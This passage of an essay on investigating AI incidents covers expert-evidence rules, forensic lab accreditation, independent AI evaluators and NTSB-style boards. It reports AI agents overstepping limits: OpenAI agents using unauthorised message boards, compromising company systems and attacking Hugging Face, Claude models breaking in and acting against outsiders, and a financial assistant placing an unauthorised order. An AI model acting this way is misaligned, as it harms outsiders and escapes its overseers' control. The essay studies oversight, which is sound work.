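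Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main tests for expert testimony. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each test. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury. For the replays of the financial assistant, the firm would need to show that the logs were adequate, that counterfactual replay is a reliable method, and that the examiner ran it correctly on the right version of the model.

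The chatbot cases in California's state courts come under different rules. Those courts still require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted, which may be difficult to show for a field as young as AI forensics.

Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that an AI system produces, such as an AI analyst's classification of a million log entries. Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on that output in testimony, and the proposal would apply the same tests when a party offers the output without an expert. It would not normally affect the assistant's transcript, which is evidence of what the assistant did and not an expert opinion about it.

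The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 the advisory committee, which Furman chairs, decided not to advance it and revised the draft. The revision would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system works, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof. The accompanying note gives as examples convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. Under the note, judges should also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it. Like PCAST's approach to human examiners, this would let a court accept a method that nobody can fully explain if its measured error rate is low enough.

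The committee planned an October 2026 symposium where technology experts would address whether the rule is needed. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ urged the committee also to discuss whether an opponent can properly challenge AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The revised draft would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law estimated in May, in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The rule may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

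Rule 702 therefore remains the main federal test for an AI incident examiner's testimony. An opposing lawyer can ask how often the examiner's method identifies the wrong cause, and nobody has measured this yet. A judge could still admit the testimony, since a known error rate is only one of the *Daubert* factors, but the examiner should say in the written report that the error rate is unknown.

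## Accrediting laboratories and certifying examiners

A method with a low measured error rate can still give wrong answers if an untrained examiner uses it or the laboratory mixes up its samples. Accreditation exists to catch such problems. An outside body inspects the laboratory and, if satisfied, formally recognises it as competent. This recognition covers only the tests listed on a public schedule.

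### What assessors check

Most accredited forensic laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard that also covers laboratories testing metals or chemicals. Assessors read the procedures, watch staff at work and look through finished cases. Between 2015 and August 2018 the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) made about 61 first assessments of British units that examine computers, phones and video. The failures below are reported in UKAS's *Further supplementary written evidence (FRS0104)*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry, and in *Quality Standards for Digital Forensics*, by Tully, Cohen and colleagues.

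| What assessors check | A failure they found |
|---|---|
| Written procedures | Staff exported results to an old spreadsheet format that stops at 65,536 rows, so a report could omit evidence |
| Validation records | Tests had shown that the software protecting seized drives from changes was not fully fit for purpose, but the unit had no alternative |
| Equipment and calibration | Forensic workstations had internet access |
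| Competence | The manager who approved staff as competent lacked the technical competence to judge |
| Case review | Reviewers checked the notes but not whether the examiner had missed data |
| Correction of errors | Of eight problems that internal audits raised in 2017, two were still open |
| Proficiency tests | A copied file's hash did not match the expected one, and nobody had found out why |

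Assessors see only a sample of the work, so accreditation cannot rule out a mistake in a particular case, as Tully and colleagues acknowledge.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 17020, is for inspection bodies, whose results depend more on professional judgement about a particular object or place. England and Wales use it for crime scenes, and some countries' accreditation bodies also apply it to forensic laboratories. An AI incident investigation has elements of both testing and inspection. Replaying a model 200 times and counting the harmful runs is a test, while weighing the replays, logs and witness statements to identify a cause is closer to inspection.

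Personal certification covers the examiner, wherever that person works. Britain once had a voluntary register of forensic practitioners, whose assessors read a selection of each applicant's reports. *Accrediting digital forensics* (Sommer, 2018) attributes the register's failure mostly to money. The government expected it to pay for itself, but applicants resented the £165 fee, and the experienced people needed as assessors earned only £40 per assessment. *Certification, registration and assessment of digital forensic experts*, a history of the British schemes, finds a general problem that more rigorous testing costs more and the applicant usually pays.

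Texas made certification compulsory by licensing individual forensic analysts. In one case the Texas Forensic Science Commission found that a toxicologist had knowingly worked without a licence and that the reports on a hair test lacked a scientific foundation.

### From voluntary tests to a statutory regulator

American crime laboratories had little outside scrutiny until the mid-1970s, when a federally funded programme sent identical samples to more than 200 of them. The results varied widely by type of evidence; 71% of the laboratories that replied gave an unacceptable answer on one blood sample, and 28% did on one firearms test. Laboratory directors responded by setting up a voluntary accreditation programme. In 1982 it approved its first laboratories, eight run by the Illinois State Police, but many others stayed out for decades.

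Houston's police laboratory was one of them. In late 2002 a local television station questioned its DNA work, and outside auditors then found poorly trained staff, bad records and a leaking roof that put evidence at risk. The city closed the DNA section. A jury had convicted Josiah Sutton of rape when he was 17, after the laboratory overstated a DNA match. He left prison in 2003 when a retest excluded him as the source of the DNA. Texas later barred most forensic analysis by unaccredited laboratories from its criminal courts.

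Britain appointed its first Forensic Science Regulator in 2008 but gave the office no power to enforce its standards. Parliament granted that power in a 2021 Act, and a compulsory code of practice took effect in October 2023. Laboratories must now tell the Regulator about faulty work that could affect a case. In the year to July 2025 the office received 183 reports of problems, 77% of them from the organisations responsible, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026). The office issued five formal demands for information and no orders to comply.

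### Motherisk

Between 2005 and 2015, the Motherisk laboratory at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children tested hair from more than 16,000 people for drugs and alcohol on behalf of child protection agencies. The agencies used the results when deciding whether parents could keep their children.

For years Motherisk relied on ELISA, a screening test that shows only that a drug may be present. Forensic laboratories confirm such a result with a more specific method before reporting it. VICE News reported that Susan Lang, a retired judge who led an independent review, found that no other laboratory used ELISA in this way. Motherisk also did not routinely wash hair before testing it, although smoke or dust can leave a drug on the hair of someone who never took it. After 2010 it adopted better confirmation tests for some drugs but continued to over-interpret the results.

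The laboratory was accredited for clinical but not forensic work, and it took part in a proficiency scheme for hair testing. But someone had submitted another laboratory's results to the scheme as Motherisk's own, according to press coverage quoted by the blog smithforensic (2015). Lang, quoted by Dark Daily, said that neither the laboratory nor the hospital seemed to have appreciated "that the testing was forensic in nature". An AI company's evaluation team could make the same mistake if a court began to rely on tests the team had designed for product development.

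The Ontario Association of Children's Aid Societies (2015) announced that child protection agencies had stopped using hair tests in April 2015 and begun reviewing their files. A later commission examined nearly 1,300 cases and found that the tests had substantially affected the outcome in 56. Few of those families got their children back, because many of the children had since been adopted.

### Accredited laboratories that failed

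Washington, DC's crime laboratory was accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 when its firearms examiners wrongly linked cartridge cases from two killings to the same gun. Experts working for prosecutors found the error and concluded that managers had concealed conflicting results. In April 2021 the accreditor suspended the laboratory's accreditation, citing credible evidence that the laboratory had deliberately hidden information from assessors, and withdrew it a month later. Assessors depend heavily on what a laboratory shows them, so an opposing party with access to the evidence may find a problem before they do.

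Sometimes an accreditor finds a problem but doesn't tell the people who rely on the laboratory's results. In 2021 the accreditor of Averhealth, an American drug-testing company, put its laboratory on probation for six months over data manipulation, failed proficiency tests and other issues. State officials were using the laboratory's results to decide whether to remove children from their parents. When they asked what the investigation had found, the accreditor said its findings were confidential, ProPublica reports.

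Proficiency tests also have a weakness, because analysts normally know when they are taking one. The Houston Forensic Science Center, an independent body that took over the city's laboratory in 2014, began hiding test samples in ordinary casework in September 2015. Its quality staff prepare a mock case with a known answer, complete with packaging and paperwork, and submit it by the usual route. When the Center extended these tests to DNA and fingerprints, it noted that they go beyond what accreditation requires (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

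From 2015 to 2018 the centre submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 of them, about 6%, as tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 blind cases in blood alcohol alone. Of these, 89 contained no alcohol, and the others included samples at 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for Texas drivers, where a small error matters most.

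*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 blind cases, in which examiners made 570 determinations and no outright errors. Determinations within a case are not independent, because they share an examiner and often a gun. Counting only the 51 cases supports an error rate below 5.7%, whereas 570 independent determinations would support a rate below about 0.5%. Examiners also answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite correct answer, which an error count alone would not show.

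### Digital forensics in England and Wales

In 2011 the Forensic Science Regulator told British digital forensics units to gain accreditation by 2015, and later moved the deadline for most of the work to October 2017. Many police forces missed the later deadline as well, according to the Regulator's *Annual Report 2017*.

In the first assessments, assessors found an average of 49 faults per visit that the unit had to correct. Accreditation took an average of 19 months from application, ranging from 9 to 26. UKAS charged between £4,200 and £16,500, excluding the cost of testing methods and writing procedures, which is probably larger. Most respondents to Forensic Focus' practitioner survey, *Challenges Of ISO 17025 Accreditation*, did not know the total cost to their organisation, but 15.1% put it at £50,000 or more.

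Uptake is still low. The Forensic Science Regulator estimated that, in the year to July 2025, 33% of work on computers, phones and other storage devices complied with the code, as did 19% of specialist video work, compared with 99.99% of human DNA analysis. The 33% may be too low, because a unit that failed in one part of an examination could have to report the whole examination as non-compliant. But some gaps are serious. In October 2023 the Regulator learned that organisations had done badly in proficiency tests on estimating a vehicle's speed from video. Courts use these estimates in collision cases. The Regulator's inquiry grew to cover 48 police and commercial organisations, none of which had the required accreditation for this work.

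Sommer thinks ISO/IEC 17025 suits laboratories that repeat the same chemical tests for years, but fits poorly with work on phone apps, which may change every two weeks. By the time anyone has studied a new app, published the findings, and built and validated a tool, the app has changed again. Tully and colleagues reply that the accreditation schedule does not name software versions. Assessors check how a unit decides whether an update needs new tests, so the unit does not have to wait for a visit after each update. This is reasonable in principle, but on follow-up visits assessors still found units that had installed updates without checking or justifying them.

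Those follow-up visits produced an average of 20 mandatory findings, down from 49. Tully and colleagues present the corrected faults as measurable improvement, and many of the faults plainly mattered. Tully was the Regulator at the time, and a co-author worked for UKAS. The figures count departures from the standard, not wrong answers, so they cannot show that examiners became more accurate. Marshall goes further in a thesis, arguing that the British regime is based on a fundamentally flawed interpretation of the standards it uses.

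At a meeting recorded in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group Minutes 2 February 2026* (2026), one member said that units sometimes spend more effort on validation than the risk justifies, and wanted clearer guidance on adopting tests that another organisation has already done. Tully and colleagues had recommended something similar, a shared and regularly updated collection of test data with known contents.

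### Requirements for an AI forensic laboratory

An AI forensic laboratory would face faster change than a phone unit, with fewer cases to learn from. Its schedule should therefore list methods together with the kinds of system on which someone has tested them. A first version might look like this:

| Method | Systems covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, hashing and storing logs | Any | Ready for accreditation |
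| Matching an agent's tool calls to another company's server logs | Agents with full transcripts | Ready after a modest trial |
| Counterfactual replay of a prompt or document | Text models whose exact version survives | Needs a validation study |
| Finding poisoned fine-tuning data | Model types and sizes in the study | Needs a validation study |
| Reading a model's internal activity | None | Leads only |

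Schedules that list techniques should also stay current longer than schedules that list products. British schedules still name device types and operating systems, and Tully and colleagues warn that this may become unmanageable as the range of devices grows.

**Secure computing.** The laboratory would hold companies' model weights and clients' private conversations, and it would replay agents that have already attacked outsiders. It would need simulated tools, separate storage for each case, and machines with no route to the internet. Assessors should try to break out of the replay environment, since OpenAI wrongly believed that its test agents had no internet access.

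A laboratory should check its methods against reference incidents, which are cases with known causes. It should use one set of incidents to develop a method and another to test it. A British toxicology laboratory, Key Forensic Services, broke the equivalent rule in 2024 by preparing its calibrators and quality-control samples from the same batch of material. An error in that batch would have affected both, so the check would have missed it. An independent review found that no case results were invalid. The test incidents also need to stay secret, because published ones may end up in the training data of the AI models that help with the analysis.

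In a blind case, a cooperating company would report a planted incident as if it were real and supply the logs. The small office described earlier, with a threshold of 8 points, would carry out about 40 full investigations a year. If it added two blind ones annually, it would take about 30 years to reach the 59 error-free cases that support an error rate below 5%, so several laboratories would have to pool their results. Blind testing is more promising for short inquiries, because the office would complete about 750 a year. If it added 38 blind ones annually, which would occupy roughly one investigator full time, it would reach 59 in about 19 months, though the result would apply only to short inquiries.

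When a laboratory changes the AI model that helps its examiners, it should revalidate by running the new version on all its reference incidents before using it on a case. An open-weight model that the laboratory runs itself is easier to manage, because no provider can update or retire it during an investigation. When the model under investigation is new, the laboratory may not have time for a full study. In Britain, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* allows an expert to use a new method outside the accredited schedule, but the report must disclose this and describe the steps taken to control the risk. An AI examiner could make the same declaration about a method nobody has tested on that model.

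### AI auditors in 2026

The existing schemes for AI auditors deal with how companies manage risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and internal checks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the auditors need their own competence criteria because the market is new. A certificate under this scheme shows that a company has a working process, but not that the auditor could work out why the financial assistant placed an unauthorised order.

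In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and whether it complies with the law, and must have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

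Under an earlier text of the bill, the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit provisions mention no licence or accreditation for auditors. They also let the developer restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. Those restrictions may be tolerable in an audit of policies, but they would be unacceptable in a forensic examination, where another expert must be able to repeat the work from the notes.

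### Should evaluators need a licence?

Under the Illinois approach, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody has to approve the auditor's competence beforehand. This is the main argument for a licence, because a developer has a reason to pick a lenient auditor, and an auditor who depends on a few large clients has a reason to be lenient. A licensing body could set a minimum standard and, like Texas, act against people who fall below it.

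Opponents of licensing can point out that few people are qualified, and that many of them have worked for the developers or with them. An expensive licence would shrink that group further and favour large audit firms over small research groups. It could also exclude outsiders like those who reconstructed part of the Hugging Face attack from public traces. Licensing may also benefit developers. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. A weak certifier would then do more damage than none, because injured people would find it harder to sue.

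The strongest reason for caution is that a licensing exam or an accreditation schedule has to specify methods, and the best methods for investigating AI incidents are still uncertain. Accreditors mostly check that a laboratory follows its procedures and has validation records, and these checks may miss a bad inference. The FBI's laboratory gained accreditation in 1998 but kept comparing bullets by the trace elements in their lead until 2005. Its chemists measured the elements accurately, but examiners sometimes testified that matching bullets came from the same box, which the data did not support. A National Research Council review, rather than an accreditor's objection, led the FBI to abandon the method.

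A sensible start would be to register the people who sign incident findings, require them to declare their clients and funding publicly, and accredit only methods that have known error rates or are simple to check, like hashing. Examiners could still use newer methods if they disclosed that those methods were not accredited. A laboratory's accreditation for each method should lapse after two years unless the laboratory publishes new results from blind cases, including failures and inconclusive answers.

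## Giving investigators independence, access and legal powers

Even a qualified examiner with a tested method needs access to the evidence. In the AI incidents of 2026, that access usually depended on the company whose model was under suspicion. Six kinds of investigator could examine such incidents, and they differ in how much of the investigation the company controls.

| Investigator | Who chooses the case | Power to compel evidence | Who pays | Who edits and publishes |
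|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | None over outsiders | The company | The company |
| Invited evaluator | The company, by inviting | None | The evaluator's donors; the company may supply computing | The evaluator, after the company's redactions |
| Embedded assessor | Both, by agreeing a scope | None | Often the assessor's donors; the company supplies computing and desks | The assessor, after the company's redactions |
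| Regulator | The regulator | Yes, within its legal remit | Taxpayers or industry fees | The regulator, which may publish little |
| Standing board | The board, under rules set by law | Yes, if the law grants it | Taxpayers | The board |
| Court's expert | A judge, once someone has sued | Through the court's orders | Usually the parties | The expert writes; the judge decides what stays sealed |

A company knows its own systems best and can start investigating within minutes, but it also has the most to lose from what an investigation finds. US federal judges can appoint their own experts, though they seldom do. These experts examine only the questions the lawsuit raises. If the parties settle, as Megan Garcia and Character.AI did, the work may stop before anyone reaches a finding.

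Regulators can have strong powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, access the models, appoint independent experts to evaluate them, and impose fines. But a regulator may not want to find that its own rules or inspections failed. A public body without regulatory powers can also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access for the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against outsiders. The institute then carried out the first investigation itself.

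### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of a company inviting evaluators in. OpenAI agreed the terms with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July 2026, and Wijk and colleagues describe them in their report:

- The three investigators were to have two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, which made six days in total.
- OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and went on to compromise more of its own systems after 13 July.
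- The investigators could answer seven agreed questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.
- They could request data and speak to researchers, nine of whom they questioned in some depth, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either.
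- OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators could describe their terms and tell readers whether important information was missing.
- METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

The agreement excluded questions about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Without the main model, the investigators could not run counterfactual replays of most of the agents. OpenAI has kept an encrypted copy, so someone with the authority could still order those replays.

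The three investigators spent 18 person-days on site, or 144 hours at eight hours a day. That is about a seventh of the 1,000 hours assumed earlier for a full investigation, even though the incident was exceptionally large.

The redactions seem to have been fairly limited. OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. But OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. Unlike the redactions, these changes aren't visible to readers, who can't tell where a comment softened the wording.

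METR discloses in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. While working on the report, the investigators were conscious that they might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected judgement calls they made in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, praise the investigators and credit OpenAI for inviting them. They object that a company with strong incentives of its own decided who investigated and what they saw, and will decide what to do about the findings. They add that the fuller data arrived late.

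METR says in its defence that the investigators stand by their substantive conclusions, that OpenAI was forthcoming and shared more data when asked, and that the exercise set a good precedent. This is a fair defence of the findings, since many of them embarrassed OpenAI and the report describes its methods in enough detail for readers to see their weaknesses. But it does not answer the complaint about scope, as good analysis cannot make up for questions the investigators were not allowed to ask. Refusing a fee does not solve the problem either, because an evaluator that takes no money from companies still needs their permission to do its work.

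Jackson and Ford quote METR's Cotra as saying that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. According to The Decoder, METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed its agreement with METR on the break-ins by Claude models, but METR does not appear to have published any findings from that inquiry by early December.

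METR did publish another study of Anthropic in November, on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about 1,100 hours over eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

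That is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. This may be enough for a forecast of research speed, but it would not be enough for a finding that a model injured someone, because the injured person and the company both need to be able to challenge the evidence.

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have improved over the autumn. When its August risk report was reviewed, Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would work in its offices with access similar to an employee's. It gave up the veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*) but can still require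 some redactions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. The independence of the consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is questionable because the firm announced a large partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude.

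OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The first three evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire develops tools for reading models' internal activity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the terms are narrower.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff approved by OpenAI can use a handful of models and read selected evaluations and many transcripts. The announcement states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. If OpenAI refuses access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.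 Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Similar terms would have removed much of the substance of the Hugging Face report, because they would have covered the model behind about 95% of the agents. The foundation's committee will get the full version of Transluce's report, but injured people and outside experts will not.

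Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo calls the right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the deal (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

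This rule would be a serious problem in an incident investigation because engineers often know why a log looks odd or who dismissed a warning, and some of that knowledge isn't written down. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes another critic, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors can talk freely only to approved employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

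Mowshowitz points out that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work may well improve OpenAI's models, but a company that OpenAI might buy should not sign a finding about OpenAI.

Embedded assessors could still make later investigations much better. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded assessor would also know which logs exist and whom to ask. But if an assessor has judged a safeguard adequate and it then fails, someone else should investigate.

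In September, OpenAI asked that assessors give it time to fix problems before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, provided it has a fixed end.

### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Tempe crash, can investigate accidents without a company's invitation. It does not regulate anyone. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, partly so that it could criticise the department's agencies. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same political party.

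A major aviation investigation runs roughly as follows:

1. The board sends investigators to the site, where they take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. They can enter premises and copy records. If someone refuses to cooperate, the board can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce evidence, and ask a federal court to enforce it.
2. The board names the "parties", which are organisations that were involved and have useful technical knowledge, such as the airline and the manufacturer. Lawyers, insurers and people representing claimants cannot take part.
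3. The parties' engineers join groups that study the engines, the recorders and so on. An NTSB employee leads each group.
4. The board publishes the factual reports and supporting documents. Each party can submit its own proposed findings.
5. The board's staff write the analysis without the parties, and the members vote on the probable cause and on safety recommendations.

The board cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, though the Department of Transportation must reply to those it receives within 90 days.

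The party system exists because manufacturers know their aircraft better than anyone else does, and the same is true of AI developers and their models. After the financial assistant's unauthorised transaction, a similar board would want engineers from the firm, the model's provider and the bank to take part in the investigation, but it would set the scope itself and write the conclusions without them.

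The US National Transportation Safety Board can remove a party from an investigation, or cut off its access to evidence, if it breaks the board's rules. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had released information about the crash before the board checked it. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to evidence on the Alaska Airlines panel blowout after Boeing discussed the investigation with reporters.

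A party can also fail to hand over evidence that investigators do not know exists. In July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The board eventually concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre fuel tank. Air-conditioning equipment beneath the tank had heated the fuel, which made the vapour easier to ignite. Boeing had studied overheating of the same tank in a military version of the 747 in 1980, but it did not give the board this study until June 1999, almost three years after the crash. Boeing said its staff working on the investigation had not known about the study.

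By then the board had measured the temperatures in the tank in its own flight tests. Its subpoena power had been of little use, because an investigator has to know or suspect that a document exists before demanding it. RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the party system for the board in 1999 and warned about the parties' conflicts of interest. It recommended that the board also draw on experts from universities and government laboratories. In an AI investigation, researchers from rival companies would have relevant knowledge, but also a commercial reason to find fault.

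### A cyber board without powers and a health body with them

From 2022 the United States also had a Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of government officials and industry experts who served part-time. It had no subpoena power. Its best report, published in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had obtained US officials' emails from Microsoft. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft online for months. Microsoft corrected the explanation in March 2024, when the board was finishing its review and had repeatedly asked about it.

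So a board without legal powers can still produce a critical report if the company cooperates. But the arrangement was fragile. The deputy chair worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft, and had to step aside from that case. The executive order that created the board required it to start with the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers had entered government networks, but the board never reviewed that breach. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies. The department did not need Congress's permission because no law had established the board.

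Since October 2023, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has had statutory powers to enter hospitals, seize documents and require people to answer questions. Obstructing it is an offence. It does not assign blame. The law forbids it from disclosing most of what people tell it, unless the High Court decides that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations.

Governments can later remove the independence that a law gives investigators. In July 2025 a review commissioned by the British government recommended moving the Health Services Safety Investigations Body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. Investigators would then promise confidentiality to a nurse while working for an organisation that can penalise the nurse's employer.

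### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The managers at the meeting did not mention it because they intended to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection interfered with the playback. The department later said Cruise had not shown it the dragging, and suspended the company's permits for driverless cars.

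Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a combative attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. But Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator also omitted the dragging. The company later agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million. In a November 2024 deal with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

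Cruise's early account was accurate about the human driver who caused the first collision, but it omitted the part its own software was responsible for. Genuine footage that ended at the first stop would have led an investigator to the wrong conclusion about the software. For an AI agent, investigators should demand the complete record from the start of the run until someone stopped the agent, and have a named company official sign a list of anything missing.

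Limiting the dates an investigation covers can exclude just as much. OpenAI disclosed in a conference talk what its agents did after 13 July, but the investigators had no chance to check that part of its account.

### Should safety findings stay out of court?

US law bars the NTSB's reports from lawsuits for damages. The board's investigators can testify about facts they observed, but not about who or what they think caused the accident. Courts can still admit the factual reports that investigators write during an investigation.

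The argument for this separation is that people will say more if their words won't hurt their employer in a lawsuit. Without it, investigators may record less, as has happened in cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of data breach responders in the United States. They found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation to keep its results confidential, and may tell the technical experts to put no recommendations in writing or to write no report at all. The company may then learn less about how to prevent the next breach. AI companies facing lawsuits over deaths have strong reason to do the same.

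The objection to sealing the evidence is that victims need it. An injured user of a hosted AI system may have only a chat history, and if a safety inquiry collected the logs and then sealed them, that user would be worse off than with no inquiry. The party system adds to the unfairness, because the manufacturer's engineers help examine the evidence long before the victims' experts see any of it.

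A better rule for AI would protect what people tell investigators but leave the original records open to courts. Giving a log to investigators should never make it confidential. Suppose an engineer at the financial firm tells investigators that the team knew the transaction check did not ask clients to confirm orders, but postponed the fix. The client's lawyers could not quote that interview, but they could still demand the message in which the team postponed the fix and question the engineer under oath.

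This protection may leave a court with less evidence, since the engineer may say less there and there may be no message to use instead. A judge should therefore be able to release an interview in exceptional cases, as the High Court can in England. The protection should not cover lies to investigators, and prosecutors should still be able to gather their own evidence. The investigators should publish their factual reports early and let the injured person appoint a technical expert, who takes part on the same terms as the company's engineers.

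### Proposals for an AI investigation body

In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a federal system for AI incidents. Agencies in each sector would collect mandatory, voluntary and public reports in a common format, and an independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents. GovAI's brief also calls for independent investigations.

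Two prominent bills in Congress deal with AI testing and liability, but neither would create an investigation board. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would create a testing programme for advanced models at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to supply code, training data and weights on request, which would give the department much of the access that an investigation board needs. They would face fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part. The AI LEAD Act, introduced the same month, would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. Either bill will have to be reintroduced if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

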